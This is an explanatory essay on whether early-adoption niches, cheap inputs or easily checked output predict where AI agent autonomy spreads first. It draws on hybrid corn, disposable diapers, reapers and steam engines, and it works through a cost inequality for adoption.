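# Do early-adoption niches predict where AI autonomy spreads first?

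## What is an early-adoption niche, and what would it mean for one to predict the spread of AI autonomy?

An early-adoption niche is a use, place or industry in which a new technology pays for itself before it does elsewhere. Some other users adopt it later, often after it has become cheaper or better, and some never do.

The same unevenness appears in AI. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Its autonomy is the extent to which it works without a person directing or approving each step. People have handed some kinds of work to agents and kept others for themselves. If the work they handed over first shares features that an observer could have recognised beforehand, those features may indicate what they will hand over next. Two possible features are cheap inputs and output that is easy to check.

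### Diffusion and the S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, and its pace varies widely. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) reports that clothes washers took over 40 years to go from a quarter of US households to three quarters, while video cassette recorders took less than ten.

The shape of the adoption curve varies less. A plot of users against time is usually a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Hall describes two standard explanations. In one, people differ in how much they would gain from the technology, and each buys once the gain exceeds the price. If most people's gains cluster around an average and the price falls steadily, the few who gain most buy first, most people buy in the middle, and the few who gain least buy last. The other explanation treats adoption like an epidemic. Everyone would gain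 equally, but people learn of the technology from their neighbours, so adoption is slow while few people know about it, speeds up as more people spread the news, and slows again when few are left who haven't heard.

Both mechanisms produce an S-shaped adoption curve. A forecaster can work out who buys first if some buyers gain more than others and it is known who gains most. But if adoption spreads only by word of mouth, the order depends on who talks to whom, and the features of the work are little help in predicting it.

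The usual formula for the S-curve is the logistic:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-a(t-b)}}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of users at time $t$, and $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. $K$ is the ceiling where adoption levels off. The slope $a$ sets how fast the curve climbs, and $b$ is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about $4.4/a$ years, which is about 4.4 years if $a$ is 1 and 44 years if $a$ is 0.1.

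Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, made this curve a tool of economics by fitting it to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts. He described adoption in each area with three numbers: an origin (when adoption began), a slope and a ceiling. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated an area's start from the year farmers planted 10 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach it until after 1948. Ceilings also differed. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 percent of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were so low and erratic that the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

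*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that the logistic pattern breaks down once the data include how intensively people use a technology as well as how many have it. Its data cover about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. Intensity of use matters for AI agents because a firm that tries one on a single invoice and a firm that runs every invoice through one both count as one adopter.

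### What a niche can and cannot reveal

Disposable diapers started as a niche product. In the 1950s, they accounted for about one percent of American diaper changes, according to *The smelly baby problem* (Postrel, 2026). They were bulky and expensive, and parents used them mostly for travel, when they couldn't wash cloth diapers. Procter & Gamble tested Pampers in Peoria, Illinois, in December 1961 at ten cents each. Mothers liked them but wouldn't pay that price. Faster machinery brought the price down to 5.5 cents, and the company began selling them nationally in 1966. By 1973 disposables had 42 percent of the market, and they later reached about 95 percent.

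A niche helps predict where a product will spread only once someone identifies the feature that made it a niche. Disposable diapers, for example, had a niche before they had a mass market. A forecaster who thought they sold to people with money to travel would have expected poor places to adopt them last, while one who thought they sold where washing was difficult would have correctly expected Puerto Rico to be among the first. Incomes there were well below those on the mainland, but many families lacked easy access to washing machines and the humid air made line drying hard. The island became one of the most successful Pampers markets after the brand arrived in 1972. This is only one case, told with hindsight.

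People also couldn't tell from the early market how widely disposable diapers would be adopted. Time's *The Great Diaper Battle*, written while Pampers were still unavailable in the South and Far West, reported that officers of the rival firm Kimberly-Clark expected disposables to win half the market eventually, a guess that was far too low.

### Two hypotheses that could be false

The cheap-input hypothesis is that people adopt a technology first where its inputs cost least. The easy-verification hypothesis is that they adopt it first where they can check its output quickly, cheaply and reliably. Both assume that people adopt a technology when the gain exceeds the full cost, including the cost of mistakes. Both sound obvious, which is a reason to state what evidence would count against them.

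The cheap-input hypothesis fails if the first users are those who want the technology most, whatever it costs to run, and there is precedent for this. *The slow search for solutions*, a 2010 review of energy transitions between 1500 and 1920, found that new energy sources often matured in niche markets whose buyers would pay more for a better service. Those sources could compete with established ones only after gradual refinement. Diapers also fit that pattern. By Time's figures, a Pamper at 5.5 cents still cost more than three times as much as a home-laundered cloth diaper. If AI agents spread first among users who value speed and care little about cost, a ranking by input cost will be wrong.

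The easy-verification hypothesis resembles an earlier idea in sociology. Everett Rogers, whose work Hall summarises, listed five attributes that influence whether people adopt an innovation. Two of them are trialability, the ease of testing it, and observability, the ease of evaluating it after the test. Rogers was concerned with a buyer's decision about an innovation as a whole, whereas the easy-verification hypothesis is stricter because it concerns every piece of work the system produces. A company can run a successful month-long trial of an agent that drafts contracts and still have no easy way to tell whether tomorrow's contract is sound. The hypothesis would be false if agents took over easily checked work no earlier than work whose mistakes surface late or never.

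Agents may take on easily checked work early for some reason other than ease of checking, such as the work already being done on a computer. Griliches had the same problem with hybrid corn. Hybrids spread slowly where corn grew poorly, but those were mostly the areas where people were poor, so either could have been the cause. On the western fringe of the Corn Belt, corn grew poorly but farmers were not poor, and hybrids still spread slowly, which helped separate the two explanations. A test of whether ease of checking matters likewise needs work that is done on a computer but hard to check, or done off a computer but easy to check.

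### From capability to delegation

Any test also needs to define what is spreading. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) separates four things that studies of AI and work often treat as one: what AI could technically do, what existing tools make available, what people actually use, and what they delegate. These layers are roughly nested, since not every capability ends up in a product and not every product is used.

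A bookkeeper's task of matching invoices to payments shows how capability, availability, use and delegation differ. An AI model has the capability if it can do the matching in a laboratory test. The feature becomes available when a software company sells an accounting package that includes it. Use occurs when the bookkeeper pastes a puzzling invoice into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it. Delegation begins when the bookkeeper sets up an agent to match each day's invoices and pass on only the cases it cannot resolve.

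Autonomy has spread only where people delegate work to AI. Capability and availability describe what a system could do, even if nobody has asked it to. Use is closer to autonomy, but a bookkeeper who uses a chatbot still chooses the invoice, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. Someone who delegates specifies the goal and the procedure in advance, then supervises a whole sequence of steps instead of performing each one.

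The layers can differ widely. Lee and colleagues compared earlier measures across several hundred US occupations. The median occupation scored 0.52 on a measure of availability that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.00 on a measure based on actual use of Anthropic's Claude models. The two scales measure different quantities, so the size of the gap means little, but ranking occupations by availability can clearly give a different order from ranking them by use.

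Usage logs cannot establish that someone has delegated a task. A chat session may cover several tasks or only part of one, and a prompt takes so little effort that it could come from either idle curiosity or settled reliance. Lee and colleagues therefore based their Agentic Adoption Index on the instruction files that people write to configure agents. Writing such a file takes deliberate effort, so it is better evidence that someone intends to hand over the work. But the file doesn't show how the agent carries out the task, and an agent may follow detailed instructions while stopping for approval at every turn. Delegation therefore comes in degrees, and a count of delegated tasks is only an approximate measure of autonomy.

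### Order, date and speed

Farmers in the American South look slow to adopt hybrid corn because good hybrids for their region began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed producers went first to areas with large markets and low costs of entry. Once seed was on sale, how quickly farmers switched depended mainly on how much they stood to gain. Griliches therefore needed separate explanations for when adoption began and how fast it went, and a forecaster who understands when adoption will begin may know very little about how fast it will go.

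A forecast of order ranks kinds of work, for example by putting software testing before bookkeeping and bookkeeping before contract negotiation, without giving years. A forecast of date gives the years, and a forecast of speed gives the time AI autonomy takes to go from rare to routine in each kind of work. Some historical evidence suggests that order is the most stable of the three. Comin and colleagues found that countries rank very similarly from one technology to the next in how much they adopt. Speed varied much more, with laggard countries catching up with leaders three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But these rankings compare levels of adoption, and a country's wealth or schooling may keep it near the top for every technology. Kinds of work may have no such lasting advantage.

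We can score a ranking with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is 1 when they match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

Griliches ranked areas by how densely farmers planted corn and by when hybrid corn arrived. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.7, with the densest areas generally getting hybrids first. Excluding the Southeast raised the correlation to 0.9. There were good reasons to treat that region as an exception, including that its public experiment stations were late to research hybrids and private seed companies faced obstacles there. But a forecaster in 1935 would have had to identify the exception in advance, so 0.7 is the fairer guide to how well such a forecast would have done.

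Suppose someone ranks five kinds of work by how soon agents will take them over. If the actual order swaps the first two and the last two, the rank correlation is 0.8 and the forecast has done well, whether the process took three years or thirty. The forecast has failed if the work ranked last goes first and the work ranked first goes last, even if its author correctly guessed that agents would be everywhere by 2030. With only five items, however, eight of the 120 possible orders would score 0.8 or better, so a random ranking would do as well about one time in fifteen.

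The forecaster must also say what level of adoption counts as arrival, because S-curves can cross. Suppose one kind of work has its midpoint in year 10 and a slope of 1, and another has its midpoint in year 11 and a slope of 0.4. The second reaches 10 percent of its ceiling more than two years before the first, but reaches 50 percent a year after it. It is defensible to say that either went first, so the forecaster must fix the threshold beforehand to avoid choosing whichever answer supports the forecast. The threshold also has to take ceilings into account, because work in which delegation levels off at 40 percent of all cases will never reach a threshold of half of all cases.

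### Places, industries, occupations and tasks

One can rank adoption by place, industry, occupation or task, and a pattern at one level need not hold at another. This difference mattered in a dispute between Griliches and rural sociologists, who had explained which farmers adopted hybrids early by the farmers' personality, education and social standing. Griliches found that some variables of this kind, such as indexes of living standards, explained little of the difference between states. He thought such traits vary much more between neighbours than between regions, because they tend to average out within a region. Profit could therefore explain why Iowa adopted hybrids before Alabama without explaining which farmer in an Iowa township would try them first.

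For AI, the troublesome gap is between occupations and tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and Lee and colleagues stress that exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could affect the work, varies considerably within the bundle. A dentist fills teeth and also writes to insurers. An agent might take over all the letters without doing any fillings, and dentistry would still sit near the bottom of a ranking of occupations. The gap is wider for evidence from older technologies, much of which compares districts or countries. A finding that cheap inputs decided which county adopted a machine first would be a reason to look for the same pattern among the tasks in an office, but it wouldn't establish that the pattern holds there.

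## Why would a technology start where inputs are cheap or results are easy to check?

Cheap inputs and easy checking both matter to a buyer because they lower the full cost of getting work done by a new method. An inequality that includes every part of that cost shows when cheap inputs or easy checking should decide which work moves to the new method first, and when something else will outweigh them.

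### The adoption condition

A task moves to the machine when

$$r + v + pL + \frac{F}{N} < c$$

On the left, $r$ is the cost of running the machine for one task, $v$ is the cost of checking the result, and $p$ is the chance that an error gets past the check. $L$ is the error cost, the loss from a faulty result that nobody catches in time. $F$ is the set-up cost, which the buyer spreads over $N$ tasks. On the right, $c$ is the full cost of the present method, including the cost of human mistakes.

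The cheap-input hypothesis concerns $r$ and $F$, and the easy-verification hypothesis concerns $v$ and $p$. Neither includes $L$ or $c$. A buyer can accept output that is hard to check if a bad result does little harm (low $L$), and can pay for an expensive machine if the present method costs even more (high $c$).

For any one task at any one time, the inequality gives only a yes or a no. An order appears once costs change. Suppose $r$ is the same for every task and falls year by year. Each task then moves when $r$ drops below

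$$c - v - pL - \frac{F}{N}$$

which we can call its break-even running cost. Tasks with a high break-even running cost move early. If the figure is negative, the task stays with people however cheap the machine becomes, unless one of the other terms changes.

### Hybrid seed and mechanical reapers

This reasoning comes from the economics of diffusion. Griliches reported that hybrid corn outyielded older varieties by about 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, so better land gained more bushels per acre. A field yielding 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, while one yielding 20 gained 3 to 4. Farmers switched faster where the gain per acre was larger and where each farm had more acres of corn.

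Farmers didn't know in advance how much they would gain. They doubted the new seed, and almost none planted all their corn with it the first time. Griliches pointed out that when results are uncertain, people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. A big improvement in yield therefore made the seed easier to evaluate as well as more profitable, and we can't separate these two effects by looking only at how fast farmers switched.

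Profit in an average year may not fully explain adoption either. In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, the economist Richard Sutch attributes the second wave of adoption to the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936, and the later acceleration to better varieties. A shock like a drought can push many users past the threshold for adoption at once, and can change the order in which they adopt if it hits some harder than others.

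Set-up cost matters more for a machine than for a bag of seed. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented mechanical reapers in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, recounts the explanation that the economist Paul David offered in the 1960s, which was that most farms were too small. A reaper cost the same however little grain it cut, so it paid only above a certain farm size. Leaving checking and errors aside, the adoption condition becomes

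$$N > \frac{F}{c - r}$$

where $N$ is the acres of grain, $F$ is the yearly cost of owning the reaper, and $c - r$ is the saving on each acre. To take invented figures, a reaper that costs 30 dollars a year and saves 75 cents an acre pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If harvest wages rise and the saving grows to a dollar, the threshold falls to 30 acres. David argued that something like this happened in the Midwest, where railroad building pushed up wages relative to the price of reapers while farms were also getting bigger.

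Alan Olmstead objected in the 1970s that farmers often shared reapers. With a threshold of 40 acres, two neighbours with 20 acres each could just about justify sharing one. Olmstead and Rhode (1995) later supported this objection in *Beyond the Threshold*, where they found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers, along with local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping. The relevant $N$ is therefore all the work the machine does, whoever owns the fields. This matters for AI because thousands of firms can share one system.

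Olmstead also faulted David for assuming that the reaper hardly improved between 1833 and the 1870s. McCormick sold two machines in 1840 and later admitted that they weren't very useful. Some of Hussey's customers complained that the cutter clogged in damp grain or left the stubble too long. Easy checking speeds up adoption only when the output is good enough. Anyone could judge a reaper's work by looking at the field, but this didn't bring early adoption because farmers could see straight away that the early machines were bad.

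### Three tasks compared

The following example applies the condition to three office tasks. All the figures are in dollars per task and are invented to show how the terms interact. Running the agent costs the same in each column.

| | Software fix with tests | Contract review | Marketing draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking cost | 10 | 250 | 15 |
| Chance of uncaught error × loss | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 1% × 20,000 = 200 | 20% × 50 = 10 |
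| Set-up cost ÷ number of tasks | 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5 | 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 | 500 ÷ 100 = 5 |
| **Total with the agent** | **39** | **504** | **34** |
| Present method: wages + cost of people's own errors | 100 + 20 = **120** | 300 + 100 = **400** | 75 + 5 = **80** |
| Break-even running cost | 85 | −100 | 50 |

Software fixes move to agents first because a programmer can check them with little effort. Running the tests and glancing at the change before accepting it catches most faults. If the price of running an agent had started at 100 dollars and fallen steadily, software fixes would have moved to agents at 85 dollars and marketing drafts at 50.

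Even if the agent were free, the firm would not have switched contract reviews to it. A lawyer has to reread most of the contract to know whether the agent missed anything, and that costs nearly as much as doing the review. Making the agent as reliable as the lawyer wouldn't be enough either. The chance of an uncaught error would fall to 0.5% and the total cost to $404, still just above the present cost. The firm would have to reduce the cost of checking to below $146 without letting more errors through.

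The marketing draft, by contrast, moves early because a dull advertisement loses only 50 dollars. Nobody can say for certain whether copy is good, and the manager who skims it misses a real weakness one time in five. That is by far the worst error rate of the three, so a forecaster who ranked the tasks by how reliably they can be checked would put the draft last. With these figures, however, the agent remains cheaper until the loss from a bad draft passes 510 dollars, after allowing for the mistakes human writers make. The same draft for a prescription drug, where a false statement could be ruinous, might well stay with people.

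The easy-verification hypothesis should therefore predict the order in which AI autonomy spreads well among tasks whose errors are about equally harmful, but poorly when the harm varies a lot.

The table also treats each task as all or nothing, although firms can automate part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In the model, a firm decides how accurate a system to pay for, and people handle whatever uncertainty remains. Each further gain in accuracy costs much more than the last because it takes much more data and computing power, so firms often do best to stop at a good system and keep some human work. Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to estimate the accuracy each task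 required. When each firm built its own system, automation was worthwhile for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. Firms may therefore automate the easy part of a hard task before they automate the whole of a task that looks easier on average.

### What counts as a cheap input for AI

The obvious input to an AI agent is computing power, and its price doesn't depend much on the field. A company that sells access to a model typically charges by the amount of text processed, whether the text is a contract or a computer program. Long tasks cost more, but this pricing wouldn't make agents spread in software before law. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds this into its model of the economy, in which cheaper computing and better algorithms help AI equally in all tasks, and the differences between tasks come from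 data.

A uniform price can still favour some work over other work, because wages differ. Four dollars of computing is a much smaller fraction of the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time than of a low-paid clerk's. David's threshold for the reaper likewise depended on the price of the machine relative to the price of labour. But if "cheap inputs" meant only inputs that are cheap relative to wages, the hypothesis would predict only that a technology starts where labour is expensive. To predict anything more, it must be about inputs that are cheaper in some kinds of work than in others.

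Data are the clearest example of an input that is cheap for some kinds of work. Customer calls leave transcripts and law firms keep their old cases, so both kinds of work have already produced training material for AI. Other work leaves few records. AI companies have hired lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce and label examples. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start" problem, because someone must pay for data before the system can do the task at all.

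Digital access matters separately from training data, because a field may have plenty of data while a particular office has no convenient way to let an agent act. An agent can read an invoice in an accounting system at almost no cost, but if the invoice is in a filing cabinet, somebody must scan it first. In the adoption condition, connecting the agent to the work is part of $F$, and supplying it with each new document is part of $r$.

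An agent also needs somewhere safe to practise. It can attempt the same software fix a thousand times on a copy of the program, but it can't repeat a negotiation with a real customer that way. Companies have begun to build imitation workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, where an agent can make mistakes without affecting a real business. These are cheap to build for work that consists of handling files and messages, but cost much more when the result depends on how other people or physical materials respond.

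The remaining difference is scale. A firm often has to pay to train an AI system before the system can do a particular task. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how that cost rises with the performance required, using an experiment on fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model extra training on examples of one task. It then applies those estimates to computer vision tasks across the US economy. Scale explained about 63 percent of the variation in AI's comparative advantage, which is roughly how cheap AI is relative to labour in one task compared with another. The paper's model projects that 23 percent of firms will use computer vision in 2035, and that those firms will employ 60 percent of workers. Large firms adopt first because they can spread the fixed cost of training over more work.

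MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* illustrates this with a bank that wants a chatbot to answer its customers. The bank must first pay to fine-tune a model on its own records. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank never recovers that cost, even if the chatbot handles each question more cheaply than an employee would. For this reason alone, people may keep doing a rare task no matter how good AI is at it.

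The 63 percent figure may not hold for AI agents. In an earlier draft, Lashkari and colleagues estimated about three quarters and used a language model to rate each task's complexity and tolerance for error, so the estimate depends on modelling choices. The figure also comes from image systems that need separate training for each task. A general-purpose agent may need only a page of instructions and access to the right files, which would make $F$ smaller and scale less important.

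Sharing weakens the effect of scale for AI, as it did for reapers. A supplier that sells the same AI service to every firm in an industry can spread its development cost across them, and Li and colleagues found that this greatly expands the range of tasks worth automating. But firms can't share the work of fitting the service to their own files and habits. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that AI will need an enormous amount of this costly customisation before it spreads through the economy. So how often an industry does a task may predict when an agent for it becomes available, while how often a single firm does the task may predict whether that firm sets the agent up.

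### Checking during training and checking in use

Ease of checking affects adoption during both training and use. Checks score the system's attempts during training so that it can improve, and later let the buyer decide whether to trust a particular result.

Checking results to train a system has different requirements from checking them as a buyer. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward based on each attempt's score. The scoring has to be automatic or nearly so, because there may be millions of attempts, but an occasional wrong score needn't ruin the training. A buyer may need to check only one result and can ask a person to do it, but that check has to catch any error that matters.

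A task can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A supervisor can tell in a minute whether a hotel room is clean, but a robot can't practise on thousands of rooms unless somebody keeps making them dirty again. Contracts can pose the opposite problem. A developer could train a system on old contracts whose problems lawyers have already marked, but a new contract has no such marks to check the system's work against. In the adoption condition, good checks in training reduce the number of errors the agent makes for every buyer. Good checks in use lower $v$ and the number of errors that get through, both of which depend on what each buyer has in place.

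The best-known argument about training comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). The "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. Wei breaks this down into five conditions:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
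- The result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse, as well as marking them right or wrong.

Easy checking helps because it lets a system learn more from its attempts. Fast, parallel checks allow many rounds of training, and accurate, graded scores make each round more informative. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is always slightly better, so the problem meets all five conditions.

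Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, the field has used. But Wei notes that a benchmark that fails any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains almost no hard-to-check tasks and can't show whether AI does worse on them. The benchmarks also measure capability, whereas delegation depends on costs the five conditions leave out.

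Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy called verifiability the best predictor of which work AI will do well, and explained it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" the work. The environment must be resettable, so the AI can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

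The first of these requirements, resetting, adds a condition about the place where the work happens to Wei's list, which is mostly about the answer and its score. A court case has a clear winner, but no lawyer can rerun it with a different opening argument. Karpathy's version therefore combines the two hypotheses, because a cheap place to practise is an input and also part of what makes checking useful in training. Karpathy's post offers no measurements, but a version of this idea can be tested with the RL Feasibility Index, a 2026 score that rates US occupations on how readily their tasks could become reinforcement-learning training.

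### When easy checking produces cheap data

Farboodi and colleagues give the connection between checking and inputs a mathematical form. In the simplest version of their model, the productivity of AI in task $i$ is

$$\psi_i = f_i D_i^{\eta}$$

$D_i$ is the stock of data from that task, and $f_i$ measures how effectively data turn into performance. The exponent $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, so extra data help less and less. If $\eta$ is 0.5, for example, four times as much data makes AI twice as productive. Firms use people or machines for each unit of work, whichever is cheaper. Either way, the work adds to the stock of data, so people who do a task help train the system that later replaces them.

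Verification enters through $f_i$. A high value could mean that the task produces usable data quickly, and Farboodi and colleagues suggest that easily verified tasks may do so. A program that passes its tests supplies an example with a reliable label, while a business strategy may supply no usable data for years. If so, easy checking works by making one input, data, easier to obtain, and the cheap-input and easy-checking hypotheses aren't independent. A statistical test could then attribute an effect of easy checking to data, or the reverse.

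The model also shows how a small advantage can grow. How much it grows depends on $\sigma$, a measure of how readily buyers substitute the product of one task for that of another. As long as $\sigma$ is less than $1/\eta$, the ratio between two tasks' stocks of data eventually settles at

$$\frac{D_i}{D_j} = \left(\frac{f_i}{f_j}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma\eta)}$$

With $\eta$ at 0.5 and $\sigma$ at 1, a task with twice the $f$ of another ends up with four times the data. If $\sigma$ is greater than $1/\eta$, the gap can widen without limit. Firms keep putting computing power into the tasks that AI already does well, those tasks generate more data, and automation may never reach the others.

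Data from one task can also improve AI at another. Farboodi and colleagues describe a case in which AI quickly takes over a "core" of closely related tasks that supply data for one another, while people go on doing most other work because little data reaches it. The next task AI takes over may then be one similar to those it already does, even if an unrelated task is easier to check. A forecaster would therefore have to measure how similar each task is to early uses of AI, as well as how easy its results are to check.

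Farboodi and colleagues assume the initial order in which AI takes over tasks. They number the tasks so that those with lower numbers start with more data and have an $f$ at least as high, and in the basic version of the model AI takes over the lowest-numbered tasks first. They also assume that productivity is the inverse of an AI system's statistical error, and they call this assumption "substantial". Halving the errors in medical diagnosis, for example, may do far more than double its value if hospitals won't accept a higher error rate. The model helps explain why an early lead might last, but somebody would have to measure $f$ for real tasks to find out whether easily checked work has that lead.

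### Two falling costs, and who pays for mistakes

Checking in use is the subject of Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task, $c_A$, with the cost of having a person verify the result, $c_H$:

$$c_A = \frac{H}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})} \qquad\qquad c_H = w\,\frac{t}{S}$$

In the first formula, $H$ is the complexity of the task, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is private data. More computing power or more knowledge makes automation cheaper. In the second, $w$ is the checker's wage, $t$ is the time until the truth about a result is known, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether an investment in a new company was good.

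Experienced people can often judge a result without waiting for the outcome, which is why $S$ lowers the cost. They also earn more. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification becomes 50 percent more expensive even though it takes half the time. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the cost of automating to fall much faster than the cost of checking. They sort work into four zones:

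| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They argue that the first popular uses of AI, including chat, images and short pieces of code, clustered where people can check the output in seconds. This pattern fits the easy-verification hypothesis, but they offer it as an observation and don't test the hypothesis against alternatives. All three uses are also digital, had plenty of training data and usually did little harm when they went wrong. Any of these features could also explain the pattern.

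Tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to verify pose a more serious difficulty for the hypothesis. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI for these tasks anyway, because a firm can keep the savings while other people bear much of the damage. In the contract example, suppose the client bears nine tenths of the loss from a bad contract, so an error costs the law firm 2,000 dollars instead of 20,000. Suppose also that skipping the check raises the chance of an uncaught error from 1 percent to 5 percent. Using the agent then costs the firm 154 dollars a contract (4 to run it, 50 for set-up and 100 in expected losses), compared with 310 for a lawyer. The firm saves money by delegating the review to the agent without checking its work, although the expected loss to firm and client together rises from 100 dollars a contract to 1,000.

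The $L$ in the adoption condition is therefore the loss to whoever decides, and liability rules can change it. Where that loss is small, adoption may depend mostly on the cost of automating and little on the cost of verifying. The four zones alone can't distinguish this case from one where errors do little harm to anyone. A marketing draft whose quality is hard to judge might also count as too expensive to verify, because nobody would pay much to make it safe, even though very little is at risk. A forecast needs a separate estimate of the cost of errors to distinguish the two cases.

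### When checking is as hard as doing the work

Checking isn't always easier than producing, as several of Wei's examples show. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following another person's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

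The adoption condition can hold even if checking work isn't generally easier than doing it. It requires only that the total cost be lower than the present cost, which can happen if checking takes 80 percent as long as the work and everything else is cheap. But the counterexamples show that a forecaster can't assume AI output is easy to check just because people find most work easier to judge than to do, so each kind of work needs its own estimate.

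That estimate can change, because people can invest in cheaper checks. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests removes the need to read a program line by line. This investment raises $F$ and lowers $v$, so it saves money only when there is enough work to check. Suppose the law firm spends 20,000 dollars on a detailed system for checking contracts, which cuts the cost of each check from 250 dollars to 100. With 200 contracts, each costs 454 dollars in total, still above the lawyer's 400. With 1,000 contracts, each costs 334 dollars, but without the new system each would cost 464, so volume alone would not have been enough. Work that people do often may become easy to check because they do it often, which makes it harder to separate the effect of verification from that of scale.

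Work can also be hard to check for several reasons, which may affect the order of adoption differently. Sometimes a reliable check exists but takes an expert's time, as with contracts. A developer with enough money can hire experts to score attempts during training, so AI may become good at such work while its output is still expensive for buyers to check.

Money helps less when results are slow to arrive. If a result takes ten years, more experts may find an early sign of it, but they can't make the result itself arrive sooner. The delay hinders both training and use, so we should expect AI autonomy to reach this work late unless mistakes do little harm or someone else bears the losses.

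Work can move to AI early even when people disagree about what counts as good, if the buyer likes the result and little is at stake. People will never agree on the best advertisement, which makes it hard to score millions of attempts consistently. But a buyer can use an advertisement they like without everyone else agreeing.

Tasks are most misleading when a quick check misses the fault. It is usually easy to confirm a flaw in a program once someone has pointed it out, but much harder to confirm that no flaws remain. Tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. In the example, the software fix was cheap to delegate because only 2 percent of fixes contained an error that the tests and the programmer missed. If less thorough tests raised that share to 10 percent, the expected loss would rise from 20 dollars to 100 and the total cost from 39 dollars to 119, one dollar less than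 a programmer costs. The tests would still run in seconds, so a rating based on the speed of the check would be the same in both cases.

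## Did steam power spread first where coal was cheap?

The first successful steam engines spread mainly where coal was cheap, but many of those places also had coal mines that needed draining. Steam is a good test of the cheap-input hypothesis because early engines burned a lot of coal and coal prices varied widely. *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen 2010) compares energy prices in several cities in the early 1700s and finds the lowest in Newcastle, on a coalfield. Londoners burned coal from the same area but paid far more for it, because ships had to carry it down the coast.

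### How the Newcomen engine worked

As miners dug deeper in the late seventeenth century, water flooded their workings. Thomas Savery built an engine that could suck water up, but only about 20 feet. Thomas Newcomen's engine, developed in the early 1710s, could drain much deeper mines. A heavy beam rocked like a seesaw, with a piston in an upright cylinder at one end and rods running down the mine shaft to the pumps at the other. Each stroke had three steps:

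1. The weight on the pump side pulled that end of the beam down and the piston up, while steam from a boiler filled the cylinder.
2. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, which left a partial vacuum under the piston.
3. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, and the other end of the beam rose and lifted water out of the mine.

The cold water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, so fresh steam had to reheat the metal at every stroke. This wasted a lot of coal.

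The engine suited pumping because pump rods only have to go up and down, and a jerky stroke does little harm. Longer rods could reach a deeper mine. Mill machinery needs a steady turning motion, which the engine couldn't supply directly. Some owners used the engine to lift water onto a water wheel that drove the machines, but this lost energy in both the engine and the wheel.

The waste of fuel hardly mattered at a coal mine. Allen quotes the engineer John Theophilus Desaguliers, who wrote in 1744 that collieries ran their engines on refuse coal they couldn't sell. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, concludes that the early engine was worth using only where fuel was essentially free or where the work was valuable enough to pay for the fuel, as in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall. In the adoption condition, free fuel means a low running cost,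 and valuable work means a high cost of doing without the machine.

### What Watt changed

James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the main cylinder could stay hot. Watt and the manufacturer Matthew Boulton installed their first successful engines in the mid-1770s.

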